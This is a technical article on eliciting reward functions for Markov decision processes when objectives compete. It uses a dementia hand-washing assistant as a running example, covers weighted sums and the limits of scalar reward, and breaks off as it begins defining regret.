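# Eliciting reward functions when objectives compete and users differ

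## Markov decision processes, rewards and trade-offs

Reward elicitation means asking people what they want and turning their answers into a reward function, the numerical objective that an automated decision-maker maximizes. It belongs to the study of sequential decisions, in which each choice changes the situation for the next one, and it draws on decision analysis, operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error). It is most needed when the objectives of a task conflict and people disagree about which to prioritize. A route planner may have to choose between saving time and avoiding heavy traffic, and an investment program between increasing returns and limiting risk. An assistant that helps people with dementia wash their hands can prompt at every hesitation so that the washing gets finished, or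 it can hold back so that the person does as much as possible alone. Families will differ on how much unfinished washing they would accept for that independence.

In each of these cases, the users face the same roads, markets or washbasin and differ only in what they want. A Markov decision process is the usual way to formalize this distinction between the environment and the user's preferences.

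### The model

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each time step, the system is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, and the system moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the hand-washing assistant, a state might record which step of the task the person has reached and how long they have been stalled. The assistant can either wait or prompt, and one transition probability is the chance that a person at the soap step soaps their hands after a prompt. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state.

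A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. This keeps the total finite even if the process never ends. The expected discounted total, averaged over the possible starting states, is the policy's value, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. (Some authors sum over a fixed number of steps instead, or take a long-run average. The linearity derived below holds in those versions too.)

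The domain is the MDP without its reward function, which leaves the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "rewardless" MDP, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the term "reward-free". All users of the hand-washing assistant share the same domain, but each has their own reward function.

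### Occupancy frequencies

It would be convenient to describe a policy in a way that does not mention rewards at all, so that one description could serve every user. Occupancy frequencies do this. In the definition that Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier of the University of Toronto use (Regan and Boutilier (2011), *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*), the frequency f(s, a) is the total discounted probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a:

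f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at time t)

Suppose, for example, that a person is stalled at one step of a task. A prompt gets them through it with probability 3/4, and waiting gets them through with probability 1/4. Once the step is done, it stays done. Let γ be 0.8. Under the policy "always prompt", the person starts out stalled and remains stalled at each later moment with probability 1/4. Each term in the discounted sum is therefore 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 times the previous one, and the pair (stalled, prompt) has a frequency of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. All frequencies must sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 5, so the remaining 3.75 falls on the state "done". Under "always wait", the factor is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, so (stalled, wait) has a frequency of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, which leaves 2.5 for "done".

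Now bring in the reward. The expected reward at time t is the average of r(s, a) over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities at that time. Discounting, summing over time and then swapping the order of the two sums gives

value = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(s, a at time t) · r(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) · f(s, a) = r · f

The value of a policy is therefore the dot product of two lists of numbers, one that comes entirely from the user and one that comes entirely from the domain and the policy. For a fixed policy it is linear in the reward: double every reward and the value doubles, add two reward functions and their values add. (The value of the *best* policy is not linear, since a different reward may call for a different policy.)

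In the small case, let each moment with the step done add 1 to the reward and let each prompt subtract c, where c measures how much this user minds interruptions. Always prompting is worth 3.75 − 1.25c and always waiting is worth 2.5, so prompting is better exactly when c is below 1. Prompting is worth 3.25 to a user with c = 0.4 but only 1.25 to a user with c = 2, who is better off waiting. The frequencies don't depend on c, so the same ones can be used for both users.

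Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy frequency of some policy. The frequencies have to balance, in the way that flows through a network do. For every state s′,

Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a)

where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the total time spent in s′, and the right side is what starts there plus the discounted inflow from everywhere else. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) has the same constraints in matrix form. Any non-negative f that satisfies them belongs to a policy, which one recovers by dividing: in state s, take action a with probability f(s, a) / Σₐ′ f(s, a′). In states that the policy never reaches, the choice does not matter.

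These constraints and the objective r · f are all linear, so finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear program, which standard software solves well. The set of feasible frequencies is a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that its corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. So when the reward is known, at least one best policy does not randomize.

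The formula also shows that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, and that adding a constant k to every reward raises every policy's value by k/(1 − γ). Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so there is no point in asking a user about either.

### Several objectives at once

When objectives compete, it is natural to score each one separately. A reward vector gives each state and action one number per objective, and a policy's value vector is the expected total for each objective. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states formally that a multi-objective MDP is identical to an ordinary one except for the reward.

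A weight vector w then says how much one user cares about each objective. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, define a user's personalized reward as the dot product of the weight vector and the reward vector. Write Rᵢ for the reward on objective i and Vᵢ for a policy's total on it. Substituting into the earlier formula gives

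value = Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) · Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ = w · V

The same linearity holds here with fewer unknowns, because a weighted reward vector is an ordinary reward function made by mixing a few fixed ones. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted sum therefore adds nothing in principle to what a single reward can express. It helps in practice because the pieces are easier to specify separately.

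An MDP with some unknown rewards can also be rewritten as one with vector rewards and unknown weights. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016) do this in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*. They give each distinct unknown reward value its own entry in a reward vector, put the known rewards into one further entry, and treat the unknown values as the weights. In their example, the choices are activities such as biking or visiting an exhibition, which are known only to be sporty or artistic. The two unknowns are what sport and art are worth to the user. If every pair of state and action has its own entry, the weight vector is the entire reward table and the value vector is f. Results about unknown rewards are therefore largely the same as results about unknown weights, except for the number of dimensions.

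### Four ways to help with hand-washing

Suppose the hand-washing assistant has two objectives, completing the task and preserving the person's independence, and can follow one of four policies. The figures below are invented, but the setting is loosely based on COACH, a real prompting system that Boger, Poupart and colleagues worked on in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*.

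- P1, prompt at once: value vector (10, 2), with completion first and independence second
- P2, wait, then prompt: (7, 7)
- P3, never prompt: (2, 9)
- P4, prompt after a long fixed delay: (4, 7.6)

The person can also do nothing, which is worth (0, 0). Unlike in P3, the washing never starts, so the person neither completes anything nor does anything independently. Shao and colleagues assume such an option exists in every domain they consider.

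Since the overall scale of the weights makes no difference to the ranking, a single number is enough to describe a user: w on completion and 1 − w on independence. The policies are then worth

- P1: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- P2: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7
- P3: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w
- P4: 4w + 7.6(1 − w) = 7.6 − 3.6w

P3 and P2 tie where 9 − 7w = 7, at w = 2/7 or about 0.29. P2 and P1 tie where 2 + 8w = 7, at w = 5/8. Never prompting is therefore best for users below 2/7, waiting and then prompting is best between 2/7 and 5/8, and prompting at once is best above 5/8. P4 does not lead anywhere. It comes closest at w = 2/7, where it is worth about 6.57 against 7 for both P2 and P3. Three users, one from each range, would see these values:

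| Weight on completion | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7 | 7.6 | 6.88 | P3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.8 | P2 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | 3.4 | 4.72 | P1 |

A system that assumed everyone wanted clean hands above all would give the first user P1, and that user would lose 4 points of value, a loss that the literature calls regret. The system can avoid this without knowing the user's exact weight, w. If it knows that w is between 2/7 and 5/8, it can choose as well as it could if it knew w exactly.

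### Why rewards are hard to state

All of this presumes that somebody can supply r or w. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, set out the problem by contrasting the two halves of an MDP. The dynamics of a domain are fairly stable, and a system can learn them from records of what happened after which action. Rewards vary from one user to the next and, outside a few settings with a simple measurable goal, leave no such records. Somebody has to ask, and has to ask again for each new user. (For hand-washing the contrast is a little too clean, since one person responds to prompts better than another. Treating the dynamics as common to all users is an approximation.)

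Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why asking is difficult. One is that people have to translate their preferences into numbers. A daughter may be sure that she would rather her father managed the taps himself, even if it takes longer, but have no idea whether her w is 0.3 or 0.4. Decision analysts have long found that people struggle to quantify the strength of their preferences precisely.

Another difficulty is the number of states and actions. Seven yes-or-no facts about the situation make 128 states, and with five actions in each there are 640 rewards to assess. Structure in the reward function can greatly reduce this number. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) studies rewards that are sums of separate terms, one for each feature of the state. In one set of its test problems with 128 states, the reward depends on only three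 of the seven facts, and six numbers describe it completely. Weighted objectives reduce the number in a similar way. Alizadeh and colleagues report a test with 128 states, five actions and reward vectors of three entries.

The last reason is that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value, and neither structure nor patience removes this confusion. A caregiver asked how good it is for the person to have soap on their hands may well say "very good", because rinsing comes next and then the job is nearly done. That answer describes long-term value, but entering it in the reward table gives a reward at every moment the hands are soapy. If the reward is large enough, the best policy keeps the person lathering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls.

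Specialists also get reward functions wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

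One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step, and never make the long walk to the food, even though each value seems sensible on its own. The participant had explained that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, but in this task quenching thirst matters only because it makes eating possible. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated how good each situation was in itself, while 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. They consider rating situations this way the main cause of the faulty designs. It does not always produce a faulty design, since more people did it than failed, and the evidence comes from a single toy task.

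A written reward that gives a means even a little value of its own can make the worst policy look like the best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. From a common state that earns 0, the agent can reach a means, which earns −1 per step. From the means it can move on to an end, which earns a large reward M and returns it to the common state. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, going round the cycle earns about 0.19 per step on average. If the written reward instead gives the means 1, a twentieth of the end's reward, the cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1. The policy that maximizes the written reward therefore stays at the means forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

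The example is designed to be sensitive, with an end that is rarely reachable and a means that is easy to linger in. Soapy hands are somewhat similar. Marklund and colleagues also show that letting people compare outcomes instead of writing numbers does not by itself solve the problem. If people judge a single step by where it leads, but the learning algorithm assumes they judge it by its immediate reward, then even with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function and treats it as a reward.

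*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) offers some evidence that ordinary users may be better at specifying rewards than the literature tends to assume, at least in small tasks. People without AI expertise watched videos of simple robot tasks and specified the behavior in two ways, once by listing the facts that should hold at the end and once by filling in a table of reward scores. In the main study, with 15 participants, 47% of the reward tables were correct, compared with 18% of the goal lists. Much of that gap came from confusion over facts that had been true midway through a video but no longer held at the end, and in two follow-ups the two methods did about equally well. Filling in rewards took nearly twice as long as listing goals, and participants found it more taxing. But the agent could not go round in loops in these tasks, and loops are where mistaking value for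 reward causes harm in both the grid world and the three-state example. The participants were also reproducing a behavior they had just watched, which is easier than working out how much of one good thing they would give up for another.

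## When a weighted sum can express a trade-off

The formula w · V fits a user only if their preferences amount to fixed weights on expected totals. Many ordinary preferences do not. For example, a daughter may insist that her father's hands get reasonably clean and, as long as they do, want him to have as much independence as possible. If a system asks her for weights, she will probably name some, and the system will then optimize something she did not mean.

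The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes the opposite view in its most general form. His "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the premises this requires. A weighted sum of several objectives requires two more premises, which are covered after the alternatives.

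### Constraints, priorities and nonlinear utilities

Let V₁ be a policy's expected total for completion and V₂ its expected total for independence. The four hand-washing policies had the value vectors P1 (10, 2), P2 (7, 7), P3 (2, 9) and P4 (4, 7.6). What counts as the best of them depends on the rule:

| Rule | Formula | Choice among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximize w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ | P1, P2 or P3, depending on the weights |
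| Hard constraint | maximize V₂ subject to V₁ ≥ 4 | P4 |
| Strict priority order | maximize V₁, and use V₂ only to break ties | P1 |
| Nonlinear utility | maximize u(V₁, V₂), here min(V₁, V₂) | P2 |

With more than two objectives, a strict priority order (also called a lexicographic order) ranks V above V′ if V is larger on the first objective where the two differ. There are many nonlinear utilities besides the minimum. A common one, the product V₁ · V₂, also picks P2.

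A weighted sum has a constant exchange rate between objectives. A user with equal weights gives up one point of independence for one point of completion whether the hands are filthy or nearly clean. Under the constraint, raising completion is worth any loss of independence while completion is below 4, and no loss above that. Under the priority order, any gain in completion outweighs any loss of independence. Under the minimum, only the lower-scoring objective counts.

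### Averages and single runs

The V in these formulas is an average over many runs of the task, but a user may care about what happens in each one. Write G for the vector of totals that a single run collects, so that V = E[G]. There are then two ways to apply a utility u:

- utility of expected totals: u(E[G])
- expected utility of each run's totals: E[u(G)]

For a weighted sum, the utility of the expected totals equals the expected utility of the totals, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities, the two can differ greatly. Suppose the utility is the product of two totals, and a policy collects (10, 0) in half of its runs and (0, 10) in the other half. The expected totals are (5, 5), with a product of 25, but the product in every run is 0. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*,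 point out that an algorithm that optimizes the utility of the expected totals therefore guarantees nothing about the expected utility. A good average may be enough for someone who washes their hands six times a day, but a patient choosing a treatment usually gets only one run.

P4, which prompts after a long fixed delay, illustrates why this matters. It is Pareto-optimal among the four policies because P1 and P2 give less independence and P3 gives less completion. Yet no weights make it the best, as the earlier figures showed. We assume for this example that each policy collects the same totals in every run.

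Consider a user who wants as much independence as possible, provided that completion is at least 4 on average. The system can toss a weighted coin before each washing and follow P2 with probability 0.4 and P3 with probability 0.6. The expected totals are

0.4 · (7, 7) + 0.6 · (2, 9) = (4, 8.2)

This mixture matches P4 on completion and beats it on independence, so the user loses nothing if the system leaves out P4. The same is true of anyone who cares only about averages. A system can mix occupancy frequencies in any proportion, so the value vectors it can achieve form a convex region, and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex region maximizes some weighted sum.

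The weights still don't determine this particular mixture. At w = 2/7, P2 and P3 tie at 7, so every mixture of the two is also worth 7. At any other weight, a pure policy scores highest. To select this mixture, the system also needs the 4 as an input.

A user who needs completion of at least 4 in every run cannot accept the mixture, which delivers only 2 in 60% of washings. P3 is ruled out for the same reason. Of the other three policies, P4 preserves the most independence, so this user wants P4, even though no weighted sum would recommend it.

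Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, raise the same objection in medicine. In their example, two extreme treatments have expected scores of (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two outcomes, and a moderate one has (4.9, 4.9). Weighted sums always reject the moderate treatment, because even at equal weights an extreme one scores 5 and the moderate one 4.9. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss averages (5, 5), but that is little help to a patient, who will get only one of them. Lizotte and Laber argue that software advising a clinician should show all three treatments. They would also keep a fourth at (4.6, 4.6), which is slightly worse than the moderate one on both outcomes, because it might be cheaper or suit a patient who is allergic to the moderate one.

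### Ranking all options

The case for a weighted sum has five premises: that the user can rank all options, that the ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility, that values add up over time, that they add up over objectives, and that the same discount factor applies to every objective.

A user who can rank all options either prefers one of any two or is indifferent between them. Somebody torn between clean hands and a parent's dignity may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. The slightest extra benefit would make an indifferent person switch, but not a torn one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer "incomparable" and cites the economist Robert Aumann's argument that forcing people to make a choice they cannot make violates their rationality. It adds that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,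 who founded expected-utility theory, had doubts about the axiom that people can rank all options.

The usual reply is that dropping the premise changes little. If the other axioms still hold, a person has several utility functions instead of one, and prefers one option to another only when every one of them ranks it higher. The person then has a range of weights instead of a single weight. Someone whose weight on completion ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 prefers P2 to P3, because P2 is better at every weight above 2/7. They cannot rank P1 against P2, because which of the two is better changes at 5/8, which is within the range. For planning, such a range works much like uncertainty about the true weight, except that asking more questions will not narrow it.

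### The axioms of expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a ranking of gambles is complete, transitive, independent and continuous, then the expected value of some utility function reproduces it. Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people systematically depart from this model. Bowling and colleagues respond that people can have a goal without behaving consistently in pursuit of it. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it is less helpful for a system that has to infer the goal from people's answers, because answering is also behavior and can be inconsistent.

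The independence axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Bowling and colleagues give the example of fruit: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple or chocolate to one that gives you a banana or chocolate. They show that a constraint on averages can violate this axiom, as the hand-washing example also shows. If average completion must reach 4, P2 is preferred to P3 because P3 fails the constraint. Mixing each half and half with P1 gives (8.5, 4.5) for P2 and (6, 5.5) for P3. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the preference reverses in favor of the P3 mixture, which scores higher on user independence.

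Defenders of the axiom say that only one side of the coin will come up, so the other side should not affect the choice. This is convincing for a single washing. But if the system tosses the coin before every washing, both sides come up during the week, and a user who cares about the weekly average has good reason to consider both. The axiom still holds if we treat the whole week as a single run, but the constraint then becomes a nonlinear utility of that run's totals.

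Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priorities violate it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954: if a ranking satisfies the other axioms but not continuity, then vectors of utilities represent it, compared in strict order of priority. They add an axiom called Safety First to describe when two levels are needed. For an outcome o† that is critically unsafe, any two gambles p and q over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above 0,

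ε · o† + (1 − ε) · p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". Even the smallest chance of disaster is thus worse than the dullest safe option. The planner has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and it looks at the reward only when two choices are equally safe.

Giving safety strict priority over benefit is an attractive way to describe a safety requirement, but taken literally, it requires the user to accept any loss of benefit to reduce a risk from one in a billion to zero. Two policies also rarely have exactly the same risk, so benefit rarely affects the choice. A large finite penalty is often enough. Suppose the user who needs completion of 4 in every run subtracts K points for each run that falls short and otherwise counts only independence. P4 is worth 7.6, P3 is worth 9 − K, and the 40/60 mixture is worth 8.2 − 0.6K. P4 is best when K exceeds 1.4, and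 this user's preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

Sensible-looking rules can produce preferences that run in a circle, even though transitivity seems the safest of the axioms and Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve such preferences. One such rule is to prefer whichever option is better on two of three objectives. If three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Majority voting in a family can produce the same pattern even if every member's own ranking is consistent.

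Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, plan directly from comparisons like these, which no scalar reward can capture. In what they call a Markov decision contest, a preference margin M(x, y) takes the place of the reward. It measures how strongly the user prefers one pair of state and action, x, to another, y, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y). An ordinary reward is the special case M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y), which rules out circles. With f and f′ as the long-run average frequencies of two policies, the first policy is optimal if, against every possible f′,

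Σₓ,ᵧ f(x) · f′(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

A random moment under the optimal policy is on average at least as good as a random moment under any other policy. For the three options above, the optimal policy spends a third of the time on each, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Colaço Carr and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and dynamics under which every deterministic policy ends up in a single recurring set of states. They prove that an optimal policy then exists that depends only on the current state, even among policies that use the whole history, and that a linear program finds it. For a domain with 128 states and five actions, the program has 769 variables, so planning without a reward function takes little computation.

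The experimental evidence is more limited. The experiments compared the learning algorithm with an earlier method that also learns from pairwise preferences, using 13 simulated control tasks. In 12 of them, the new algorithm's confidence interval for learning efficiency was higher than the earlier method's or overlapped with it. Only two of the 13 tasks involved circular preferences, and the rest had ordinary rewards. The margin also compares single moments, so without a richer state it cannot express a requirement on a whole run, such as completion of at least 4 every time.

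### Adding up over time

Expected utility attaches a number to a whole history. To break that number into step-by-step rewards, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same experience t in front of two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), whatever the futures are. They assume finite sets of observations and actions, and preferences over gambles on finite histories. They then prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest step, such that

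u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every history h. A reward that depends only on the latest step is called Markovian.

A caregiver who will accept a prompt at the soap step or at the rinsing step, but not at both, violates this axiom. If a Markovian reward made both acceptable policies optimal, prompting and waiting would have to be equally good at each step. Prompting at both steps, or at neither, would then also be optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a two-state example with this structure, along with efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward can express a given task and construct such a reward if one exists.

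The standard reply is to enlarge the state. If the state records whether the system has already prompted, an ordinary reward can penalize a second prompt. Bowling and colleagues handle risk aversion the same way. The penalty K for a run with too little completion also works once the state includes the completion collected so far.

This reply makes the planning problem larger. Peng and colleagues consider a taxi with three time steps left, which can complete three rides in neighborhood A, two in neighborhood B, or one in each. No weights favor the balanced plan, because the weight on A would have to be at most 1/3 for it to match the plan that stays in A, and at least 1/2 for it to match the plan that serves only B. To carry out the balanced plan, the taxi must first serve a ride in A and then, in the same place, drive away, so what it should do there depends on the rides so far.

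Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, therefore plans over the current state, the totals collected so far and the number of steps left, and rounds the totals to a grid to keep the problem finite. If the horizon is finite, the rewards are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and the utility has no sudden jumps, a fine enough grid guarantees that the policy's expected utility is within any chosen distance of the best possible. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of objectives. A rule such as "at least 4 in every run" has a sudden jump at 4, so the guarantee does not cover the user who wants P4.

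In a simulated taxi task with five queues of passengers, the algorithm reached a geometric mean of 2.3 deliveries per queue, compared with 1.2 for the best alternative. A policy with equal weights scored 0 because it left at least one queue unserved. But with two queues and the minimum as the utility, a simple rotation between two single-objective policies scored 4.1 and the algorithm scored 3.0. Peng and colleagues used a much coarser grid in these tests than their guarantee requires.

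### Adding up over objectives

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for weights in 1955, originally for combining the preferences of different people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for sequential decisions. Treat each objective as if it had its own ranking of gambles, and suppose that all these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility. Suppose that the user's overall ranking obeys them too, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every single objective is. The overall value must then be

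V = c + Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ

for some constant c and fixed weights wᵢ. The argument also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. It does not ensure that the weights are positive, which takes the stronger condition that the user favors whatever all the objectives favor.

The indifference condition is the questionable one. A guaranteed (5, 5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) both average 5 on each objective, so someone judging by either objective alone would be indifferent between them. But a user who wants some of each in every run would prefer the guaranteed (5, 5).

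A weighted sum can express such a user's preferences if balance within each run is added as a third objective. The penalty K worked this way, by putting a weight on the event that a run falls short. But this fix is trivial if one may add objectives without limit. In the extreme case, every pair of state and action becomes an objective, and the user faces hundreds of questions again. Weights are useful when a short list of objectives captures what people care about, which has to be tested in each domain.

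### Discounting every objective alike

People often care about different objectives on different time scales. Clean hands matter today, while the habit of managing alone may matter for months. Pitis shows with a small example that this is enough to cause trouble. At each step an agent chooses work or play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives

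- always play: 1.00
- always work: 3.00
- play once, then always work: 3.20
- play twice, then always work: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same four numbers tomorrow, so it puts off work again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan on the list.

Pitis's impossibility theorem generalizes the example. It assumes that each objective's ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms and is dynamically consistent, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's. The combined ranking must meet the same conditions and rank two options equally whenever every objective does. Every objective must also affect the combined ranking, and the method of combination must work for any set of objectives. No method meets all these requirements if the domain offers at least three policies of which none is a mixture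 of the other two. The proof shows that the combined ranking would need the same discount factor as each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different ones. With equal discount factors, a fixed weighted sum works.

The system can solve this problem by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. After one round of play, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. The state needs only one additional number per objective, and the user still specifies only one set of initial weights and the discount factors.

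It also lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis regards this as a drawback and suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade, which sacrifices some consistency. Lizotte and Laber similarly worry that experiencing a treatment may change how patients weigh symptom relief against side effects. No formula predicts that change in advance, so their method lets the decision-maker reconsider at each decision point.

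### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They also stated that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They described multi-objective learning as a specialized problem whose solutions do not usually generalize.

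Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that linear weights miss solutions where the Pareto front dents inward, and that no scalar can represent a strict priority order. They also reversed the argument about generality, since a scalar is a vector with one entry and methods for vector rewards therefore cover the scalar case, but not the other way around. As P4 shows, the objection about dents applies to users who care about single runs and to systems that cannot randomize, but randomizing removes the dents for users who care only about averages.

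Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if any scalar Markovian reward reproduces a user's ranking of all policies, including bad ones, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. The reward must leave the original problem's states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. Therefore, no such reward can express strict priorities, the minimum of the objectives or hard constraints, apart from degenerate cases such as a minimum in which the same objective is lowest under every policy. This result fits the formula r · f. Every Markovian reward ranks policies by a linear function of their frequencies, and if only the objectives' totals matter, that function must be linear in the totals.

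The reward must match the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that some reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For P4, the reward could be 1 point whenever the system does what P4 would do and 0 otherwise. Silver and colleagues are right in this weak sense, and they say themselves that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behavior. But writing down that reward requires already knowing that P4 is the answer, which is what eliciting a reward is meant to find out. Skalse and Abate add that the best policy is often out of reach in complex problems, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

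They reach a similar conclusion about risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same way, including sequences that the dynamics rule out, then the total under one reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. So if any of the standard formulas for risk aversion is applied to a risk-neutral user's totals, no Markovian reward can produce the resulting totals. This conflicts with the statement by Silver and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they allow the environment to respond to the entire history, and the theorem does not cover rewards computed from the history.

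Vamplew and colleagues give another argument for keeping objectives separate, which holds even if every user's preferences are linear. A system trained on one scalar reward learns nothing about the individual objectives, so it has no basis for adapting when the trade-off changes. If the objectives are kept separate, the system can learn about all of them while acting on the current weights, then adapt almost immediately when the weights change.

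## Choosing a policy while the reward is only partly known

Even if a weighted sum fits a user's preferences perfectly, the weights are unknown at first. The person at the washbasin cannot wait for the system to learn them, so it has to choose a policy using the information it has so far. One approach is to keep track of every reward function the user might have and pick a policy that is acceptable under all of them. "Acceptable" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different policies.

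### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set, written ℛ here, contains every reward function that is consistent with what the system knows about a user. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that it is a bounded polytope:

ℛ = { r : Cr ≤ d }

Each row of the matrix C, together with the matching entry of d, is one linear constraint on the reward. The user or an expert can give some constraints at the start as rough bounds, such as that a prompt lowers the reward by between 0 and 2 points. Others come from answers to questions such as "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where a yes raises the lower bound on that entry of the reward table to b and a no lowers the upper bound to b. A comparison of two whole policies also gives a linear constraint. If the user prefers the policy with frequencies f to the one with frequencies g, then r · f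 ≥ r · g, and the system can compute f and g from the domain.

Behavior is another source of constraints. If a caregiver handles the washing in a certain way, and the system assumes that this way is best for her, then r · f ≥ r · g must hold for every alternative g. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behavior, starts from assumptions of this kind. The assumption is strong, since she may never have tried anything else.

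An MDP with such a set in place of its reward function is called an imprecise-reward MDP (Regan and Boutilier, 2010, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*). If the user's reward is a weighted sum of known objectives, the constraints apply to the weights instead. In the hand-washing example, ℛ at first contains every w from 0 to 1. If the user then prefers P2 (wait, then prompt) to P1 (prompt at once), w is at most 5/8, the weight at which the two tie.

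Constraints only remove rewards from ℛ, so a single mistaken answer can permanently remove the user's true reward. The guarantees below hold only while the true reward is in ℛ.

### Regret and its worst case

Regret, the value a user loses by not getting the best policy for their true reward, takes several steps to define when that reward is unknown. Let f and g stand for the occupancy frequencies of policies:

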